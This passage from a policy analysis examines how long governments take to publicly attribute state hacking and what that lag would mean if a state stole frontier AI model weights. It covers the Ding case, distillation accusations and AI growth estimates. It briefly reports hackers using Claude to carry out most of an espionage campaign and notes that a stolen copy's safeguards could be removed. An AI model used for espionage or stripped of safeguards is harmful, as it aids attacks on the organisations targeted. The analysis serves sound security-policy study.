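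Obama said he and Xi had not discussed specific cases. Xi said the United States could raise its concerns through existing channels, and that neither side should "politicize this issue". The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and planned to review those answers twice a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Officials had met twice by June 2016, and in August the Chinese side said a hotline was working, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*.

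Washington also applied public pressure. In May 2013 the Pentagon accused the Chinese government and military of hacking American companies, and a year later prosecutors charged five Chinese officers. Shortly before the summit, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions, and Obama said he was considering measures to show that this was more than "us being mildly upset". The deal shows that a government can negotiate over a whole class of thefts without attributing each one, but because Washington had already accused China, it doesn't show that a government can do so without accusing anyone.

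A chapter in the Levite and colleagues volume proposes more permanent private channels, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their warships and aircraft had often harassed each other at close range, sometimes with fatal results. The two governments agreed to send complaints through their attachés and review them every year, which reduced the pressure to respond publicly. The chapter acknowledges that cyberspace is harder to police, partly because many more kinds of actor operate there.

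### How far did Chinese hacking fall?

The most widely cited figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security firm FireEye. FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. Of those break-ins, 182 affected American organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives three of the monthly counts.

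| Month | Compromises by suspected Chinese groups |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | more than 70 |
| July 2015 | 40 |
| May 2016 | fewer than 5 |

This matches the 90% fall over two years that Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported. But nearly half of the drop between April 2014 and May 2016 had happened by July 2015, two months before the deal. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014. It also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, and thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

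The count is probably too low for its last few months, because FireEye published its report in June 2016 and would have missed any intrusion from that spring that nobody had yet found. Its figures also depend on which organisations were its customers.

FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) contrasts the 60 to 70 Chinese groups that researchers tracked in 2013 with the 13 that broke into companies after the deal. The numbers may not be comparable, because the 13 are only the groups that FireEye saw breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

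Rob Joyce, then a senior NSA official, gave some support in 2018 to the view that the decline was real. He said that Chinese cyber espionage had fallen "dramatically" since the agreement, but he added that China's hacking had by then gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. Jon Bateman, in the volume by Levite and colleagues, concludes that China eventually returned to its earlier level of activity, which would mean the improvement lasted a few years at most.

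### Why did it fall?

Some Obama administration officials thought the decline proved that their approach had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The timing fits the May 2014 indictment better than the 2015 deal. But Xi had taken personal charge of Chinese internet security policy in February 2014, and was already cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Hackers moonlighting for companies would have been an obvious target. FireEye attributed the change to a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, without saying how much each contributed.

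Adam Segal, a specialist on Chinese cyber policy, warned against treating the figures as proof that the deal was working (Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*). Soon after the summit, an article in War on the Rocks had proposed testing whether Xi meant to keep his promise by checking if Chinese hacking fell dramatically within weeks, because the military would cut back first. This test is hard to apply because the decline began more than a year before the summit.

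The hackers may also have become harder to detect. The security firm CrowdStrike described a "mission shift" from the military to China's civilian security ministries, but saw no change in China's intentions, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* explained that groups linked to the Ministry of State Security stayed active and hid their work better than the noisier groups before them. FireEye's count could therefore have fallen partly because FireEye missed some intrusions.

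The wording of the deal makes it hard to tell whether China broke it. The American think tank CNAS (2018) found fairly little evidence of hacking since 2015 that blatantly violated the terms. FireEye noted, for example, that navigation technology could serve both a country's military and its companies. To prove a violation, investigators would have to show who used the stolen files and why.

American pressure probably had some effect, since the decline began soon after the indictment and deepened before the summit. But China was reorganising its hackers during the same period, and FireEye's data cannot separate the two causes. The deal can explain only the later part of the decline.

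### Which penalties require a named culprit?

Bateman writes that US law requires the government to name the targets of its sanctions and prosecutions, but not of its cyber counterstrikes. The targets it must name do not have to be states. Obama said in 2015 that his sanctions powers were aimed at "entities or individuals that we can identify" and not at governments. EU law also treats sanctioning hackers as separate from blaming their government.

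| Response | Whom the government has to name publicly |
|---|---|
| Disconnecting software or deleting malware | nobody |
| Private warnings and negotiations | nobody |
| Expelling diplomats | nobody |
| Cyber counterstrikes (US law) | nobody |
| Sanctions | the people or organisations on the list |
| Criminal charges | the defendants, once the court unseals the case |
| Joint public condemnation of a state | the state |

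In practice, naming the target of a penalty often reveals the state behind the intrusion. Prosecutors could hardly have charged five serving Chinese officers without accusing China. When the United States punished Russia over SolarWinds in April 2021, it restricted trade in Russian government debt, which would have been hard to explain without blaming the Russian government. Slow attribution therefore delays these penalties, even though the law may not require a government to name the state.

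### Does public blame change a state's behaviour?

American officials usually say that they name states to deter them. Bateman cites a survey of fifteen senior American professionals in which deterrence was the most common explanation. Officials may hope to change a government's policy, or just to make life harder for individual hackers, who risk losing the chance to travel or work for legitimate security firms. Bateman also lists purposes that do not depend on changing the accused state's behaviour, such as helping network defenders and building ties with allies, which Egloff and Smeets include in their framework too. He adds that an accusation can satisfy voters who want a response.

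Most American experts believe that embarrassment alone will not make a state give up hacking, because the information is worth the damage to its reputation. Critics point out that state-backed attacks on American targets have become more numerous and more serious despite more frequent accusations. Defenders reply that the United States has not suffered a catastrophic attack. This is weak evidence for deterrence, since states may have other reasons not to launch one. Bateman calls the deterrent value of public attribution "an open question", because outsiders see only some of the hacking and cannot easily separate the effect of an accusation from other influences on a government.

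Volt Typhoon is one of the clearer failures of public attribution. The United States and its allies named China in May 2023, and Chinese officials called the accusation American disinformation. In August 2024 a Microsoft threat intelligence director said the group was still attacking the same kinds of target with "consistency and persistence". SWP concluded that political attribution had not perceptibly changed the group's behaviour.

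Exposure can have smaller effects on particular groups. FireEye described one group that replaced many of its hacking tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014, though it kept using some of the exposed ones. Another appeared to stop attacking American organisations after 2014 but broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan. A third did not change the tools it used against chemical companies. Bateman says many experts think these effects have weakened as public accusations have become routine.

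A quick attribution may influence other people more than it influences the hackers. In 2016 the US government was slow to blame Russia for the leak of material stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign, so the material circulated without an official challenge. In August 2024 several American news organisations received internal documents from Donald Trump's campaign and declined to report their details because they suspected that a foreign power had stolen them. Microsoft and US intelligence agencies supported that suspicion. The editors might have made the same decision without that support, but in a case like this an official statement is useful only if it comes before publication.

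### The data stayed stolen

No government appears to have recovered the copied data in any of these cases. Agencies could cut off the hackers' access by disconnecting Orion, but they could not retrieve files that had already been taken. The FBI deleted web shells from Exchange servers, but that left any stolen email on the hackers' computers. Obama and Xi made a promise about future thefts, and sanctions and criminal charges punish people for past ones. Even if a government seized one copy of the stolen files, it could not be sure there were no others.

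CISA warned in January 2021 that even the repaired version of Orion might be risky to use. The hackers had spent a long time inside the system SolarWinds used to build the software, and CISA thought this probably put them in a strong position to find flaws that nobody else knew about. It told agencies to weigh that risk before using Orion again.

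## What would the same lag mean for a stolen frontier model?

The United States named the state behind SolarWinds 123 days after the public learned of the intrusion, and the state behind the Exchange attacks after 139 days. If a victim's government took that long to name a state that had stolen the weights of one of the world's best AI models, the newest models by then could probably complete tasks about twice as long as the stolen model could, and a model similar in ability to the stolen one might be free to download.

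The thief would have lost much of its advantage before any government publicly accused it. The accusation could still help punish the theft or discourage the next one, and the government could act privately before making it. But comparing models leaves out the faster progress the thief could make in its own AI research during those months.

By late October 2026, no developer or government appeared to have confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights, so there is no known case from which to measure the lag. The nearest precedents involve other kinds of theft or misuse.

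### The nearest precedents

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so the theft did not include weights. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. It reported that executives had told staff and the board in April 2023 but had not told the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, there was no state to name, but they reached that conclusion without the FBI, and the public heard nothing for at least 14 months.

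The dates are clearer in the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), from May 2022 to May 2023 he copied confidential files into a note-taking app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. On 8 December 2023 Google asked him about some newer uploads, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his network records and found the older uploads, more than 500 files in all.

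Google passed this information to the FBI within days, according to The Wire China. Agents carried out a search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. A grand jury charged him on 5 March, 67 days after Google discovered the older uploads.

Those charges named Ding but no state, and a Justice Department official announcing them referred only to "Chinese competitors". In February 2025, 13 months after Google's discovery, prosecutors first alleged that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, but they still did not allege that Beijing had sent him.

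A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official said he stole the technology "on behalf of China's government". That August the judge overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit China's government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what he knew between May 2022 and April 2023. He applied to a state-sponsored talent programme months later, and that application was part of the evidence about China.

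The trade-secret convictions stood, and Ding received a sentence of just under a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. They would help someone build a computer for training models but did not contain a trained model.

Anthropic publicly named a state about two months after it detected hackers misusing its model, Claude, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company detected the activity in mid-September 2025. On 13 November it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence". The hackers had tried to get into roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases, taking data from those organisations, not from Anthropic. No government appears to have repeated the attribution on the record, so the government lag can't yet be measured.

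### Copying a model by asking it questions

The 2026 accusations against Chinese AI companies come closest to the theft of a model. They concern distillation, or training one model on the answers of a better one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A company that distils a competitor's model can imitate some of its abilities but does not get its weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It explained how Anthropic had identified each company. For example, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When it announced the espionage campaign, Anthropic had made the more serious claim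 that a state was involved, but had not given comparable evidence.

People had suspected distillation for much longer. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had noticed by 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not accuse the Chinese state.

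The White House made a formal accusation in a memo on 23 April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) and Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) presented it as an accusation against China. But according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo blamed foreign entities based mainly in China, which describes their location rather than the Chinese state's responsibility.

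The NSA, the FBI and CISA named six companies on 8 September: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. CyberScoop adds that the agencies considered distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

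This comes close to blaming the Chinese state, but a government can know what its companies are doing without being responsible for it. The advisory's title, as published by the NSA, also refers to "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies". Under the definition used for the other cases, the distillation campaigns have still not been publicly attributed to a state. If the advisory did count, the lag would be 20 to 32 months, depending on when in 2024 somebody first recognised the activity.

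| Case | Discovery | First public accusation | Weights stolen? | State named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI breach | by April 2023 | none | no | no |
| Ding's thefts from Google | December 2023 | 5 March 2024, a person | no | no; prosecutors alleged only an intent to benefit China |
| Espionage using Claude | mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025, by Anthropic | no | yes, by a company only |
| Distillation of American models | 2024 | January 2025, a company, by a US official | no | no, though agencies alleged probable awareness |

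### Would a theft of weights be easier to attribute?

Some features of a weight theft should help investigators. A large model's weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a thief could not paste them into a note-taking app as Ding did with his files. A developer that watches for large transfers has a reasonable chance of noticing one. The list of plausible suspects is also shorter than for a theft of ordinary email, because running a frontier model for many users or long research projects takes a lot of advanced chips.

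But the speed of Anthropic's accusations is probably a poor guide to how quickly a model thief would be named. In both of its cases, the culprits had to keep using Anthropic's service, and they left account details and request records each time. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer again. Investigators would have to rely on traces of the break-in, as they did in the much slower SolarWinds case.

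If an employee took the weights, investigators might, judging by the Ding case, identify the person in weeks but still fail to connect the theft to a state. Prosecutors had more than two years between Google's discovery and the end of the trial, and the judge found the link to the Chinese government too weak. A minister would not have to meet the standard of a criminal court, but other governments would probably ask similar questions about who had directed the thief.

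Pressure to punish the culprit already makes governments cautious, and it would probably be stronger after the theft of a frontier model. The developer might also want to protect its share price or conceal how the thief got in.

Officials would probably privately suspect a particular state within days or weeks, but there is little reason to expect them to name it publicly much faster than they did after SolarWinds or Exchange.

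### How far does AI advance during the wait?

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes successfully half the time. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months. Britain's AI Security Institute also estimated about four months, using a stricter success rate of 80%.

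With a four-month doubling time, or about 122 days, the horizon grows during a lag of *t* days by a factor of 2^(*t*/122).

| Lag taken from | Length | Clock starts at | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | 22 days | notice to the victim | 1.1 times |
| SolarWinds | 123 days | disclosure | 2.0 times |
| Exchange | 139 days | disclosure | 2.2 times |
| Storm-0558 | 292 days | discovery | 5.3 times |

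Measured from discovery, the SolarWinds and Exchange lags are about four and a half and six months, and the growth rises to about 2.2 and 2.8 times, respectively. The growth also depends on how fast the horizon doubles. In January 2026 METR estimated that it had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that rate the first three figures in the table would be 1.2, 2.6 and 3.0.

A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful, or twice as good at hacking or designing weapons. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models had reached that level by spring 2026, so the recent trend is uncertain. Applying the same formula to the 41 months of the OPM case gives growth of more than a thousand times, which is mostly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

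A lag of 22 days would therefore leave the stolen model close to the frontier. After four or five months, it would probably be well behind, even if the trend slowed somewhat.

### When could anyone download something as good?

The thief's advantage depends more on what it could have obtained without stealing than on the newest model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that these models trail the frontier by about four months. If the stolen model's release, its theft and the disclosure of the theft all happened on the same day, an open model would match the stolen one about 17 days before an accusation that took 139 days.

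DeepSeek itself estimated that its V4 model trailed the best models by "approximately three to six months", according to Lawfare. A 139-day lag before the accusation falls in the middle of that range, so an open model may or may not have caught up by then.

Epoch also finds that the median model at the top of its capabilities index stays there for about seven weeks. By day 139, nearly three times that long would have passed, so other developers would probably have overtaken the stolen model, but the thief would not necessarily have access to their better models.

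In practice the theft, disclosure and release would fall on different dates. A thief might take a model before its developer released it, and nobody might notice for a while. If *a* is the number of months between theft and release, and *d* the number between theft and disclosure, the accusation comes before an open model catches up only if:

*d* + lag < *a* + 4

For example, a thief might take a model two months before its release, and the public might learn of the theft a month later. If the government then took 139 days (about 4.6 months) to name the state, it would do so 5.6 months after the theft. An open model would catch up with the stolen one less than two weeks later, six months after the theft. If the theft went unnoticed for 14 months, as the Electoral Commission intrusion did, the model would probably be obsolete before anybody started to investigate.

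The four-month figure may not apply to an unreleased model. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have progressed quickly in part by distilling American models. They can't distil a model that hasn't been released. If American companies became better at preventing distillation, open models might also fall further behind, and stolen weights would stay valuable for longer.

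Anthropic's experience with MiniMax, a Chinese company, gives some idea of how quickly an old model loses its appeal. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But MiniMax could switch easily, while someone who had stolen a model's weights would have to steal again to get newer ones.

### What could the thief do in the meantime?

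The comparison with open models suggests that a stolen model would have little value after a few months if the thief only used it as it was. A thief that used it for AI research could keep some of what it gained.

If the stolen model made the thief's research *m* times as fast for *t* months, the thief would gain (*m* − 1) × *t* months of extra progress. Over 4.6 months, the gain would be about 2.3 months at 1.5 times the normal speed and about 9.2 months at three times. The thief would keep that progress even after everyone else could download an equally good model.

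Nobody outside the leading developers has a good measurement of *m*. It would be smaller for a thief that already had a model nearly as good. It would also depend on computing power, since researchers need chips to run the stolen model and to test the ideas it generates. Lawfare notes that Huawei's AI chips perform worse than Nvidia's best ones, and that Chinese companies can't yet make as many. A Chinese developer might therefore gain less from an American model than the Americans did.

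The thief could also use the model for hacking right away. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, and Anthropic banned the accounts it identified during a ten-day investigation. It could not have banned a copy running on the hackers' own computers, and the hackers could have tried to remove that copy's safeguards.

A public accusation would not stop any of this by itself. To reduce the thief's gain, a government would have to disrupt the thief's data centres, restrict its access to chips or make it fear something worse. Officials can begin some of these measures privately, as they did in earlier cases, and other developers can start looking for the same intruder before anyone publicly names a state. For those purposes, when the government privately identifies the state matters more than when it announces its conclusion.

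### How fast do *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Strategy* assume attribution would be?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, imagines a theft that is privately attributed to a state almost immediately. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company. An AI system monitoring the company's network detects the transfer, and executives tell the White House. The signs of a state's involvement are unmistakable. The president soon retaliates by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's leading AI company.

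The scenario's speed is plausible for detecting the theft and forming an initial suspicion. It is more doubtful for getting from "a state did this" to "China did this", which took investigators much longer in some real cases. That step is shorter in the scenario because there is only one obvious rival. American intelligence might also have sources inside the Chinese project. But even a strong suspicion can be wrong. After the Electoral Commission breach, former British intelligence chiefs first suspected Russia.

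In the scenario, the American government retaliates once it is privately convinced that China is responsible, so a four-month wait for a public accusation would not change what happens next. Even with quick attribution, the early retaliation achieves little because China has already moved much of its computing power to a well-defended site.

The value *m* = 3 comes from Agent-2, which triples its developer's rate of algorithmic progress. This assumption makes the first few weeks after a theft very valuable. If real models speed up research by much less, slow attribution would do correspondingly less harm.

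*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It also urges governments to protect model weights, particularly from terrorists and other rogue actors, but does not appear to estimate how long a government would need to attribute a theft.

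Their form of deterrence requires states to know what their rivals are doing, but not to announce it. A theft of model weights could make it harder to know. Rivals can look for the large data centres a state needs to train a frontier model, but a state that steals one can skip the training and may be able to start using it with equipment that is harder to spot. If its rivals haven't worked out who has the copy, they don't know whose project to watch.

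A mistake would also be more dangerous under this strategy than in an ordinary espionage case. A government can withdraw a false accusation, with some damage to its reputation, but it can't easily undo an attack on a data centre. Private attribution would therefore have to be both fast and very reliable, and there is little public evidence on whether intelligence agencies can achieve both.

### Could governments shorten the wait?

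One proposal is to make AI developers report thefts to the government promptly. The best argument for it is the OpenAI breach, which the company did not report to the FBI. A reporting duty would have changed much less at Google, which told the FBI within days.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it counts the theft of weights as one only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign government quietly copied a model to speed up its research, the developer might never have to report it. A better rule for this purpose would cover any suspected theft of weights and let the developer report confidentially while investigators were still watching the intruder.

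Even a good reporting law would mainly let the government start investigating sooner. It would not have helped much in the OPM case, where officials knew the culprit within months and chose to say nothing.

Governments could also agree with their allies, before any weights are stolen, on what evidence they would need to accuse a state. American officials spent months recruiting partners for the Exchange accusation. The likely partners could decide which records a developer should keep, which technical findings they would accept and how confident they would need to be. They could also decide whether a case against a company or contractor would be enough to blame its government, a question that arose in both the Ding and distillation cases.

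The United States has started to do something similar for distillation. The State Department told diplomats to raise the problem with foreign governments, in a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, which could help them check one another's findings. Partners will still have political reasons to hesitate. The Chinese embassy in Washington has denied the accusations, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats them as a pretext for tighter technology controls.

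An agreement on evidence would save time only if governments accepted it before they knew which state they would have to accuse. Some may refuse, but even with a partial agreement, governments could avoid arguing about technical standards in the weeks after a theft.

The last option is to prepare penalties. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a US House committee advanced in April 2026, would require the government to assess attempts to extract models, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also called for specific accountability measures to supplement the White House memo, and for a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

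The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act allows the United States to impose sanctions for stealing trade secrets. The government first used it on 24 February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Congress had passed the act more than three years earlier, which shows that having a penalty available does not ensure that officials will use it quickly.

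Ding's case is another example. MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* that the State Department sanctioned his business network in October 2026, while he was appealing his conviction. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They came nearly 34 months after Google had discovered the older uploads.

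Prepared penalties would probably help most if officials also had a deadline for deciding whether to use them. For example, the government could be required to give a few members of Congress its best assessment of the culprit within 30 days of a developer reporting a theft, and then either name the state or explain privately why it would not. This would let officials protect sources but keep them from delaying the decision for months while they prepared an announcement. A deadline could also push them to accuse somebody on weak evidence, so they would need to be allowed to say that they did not yet know.
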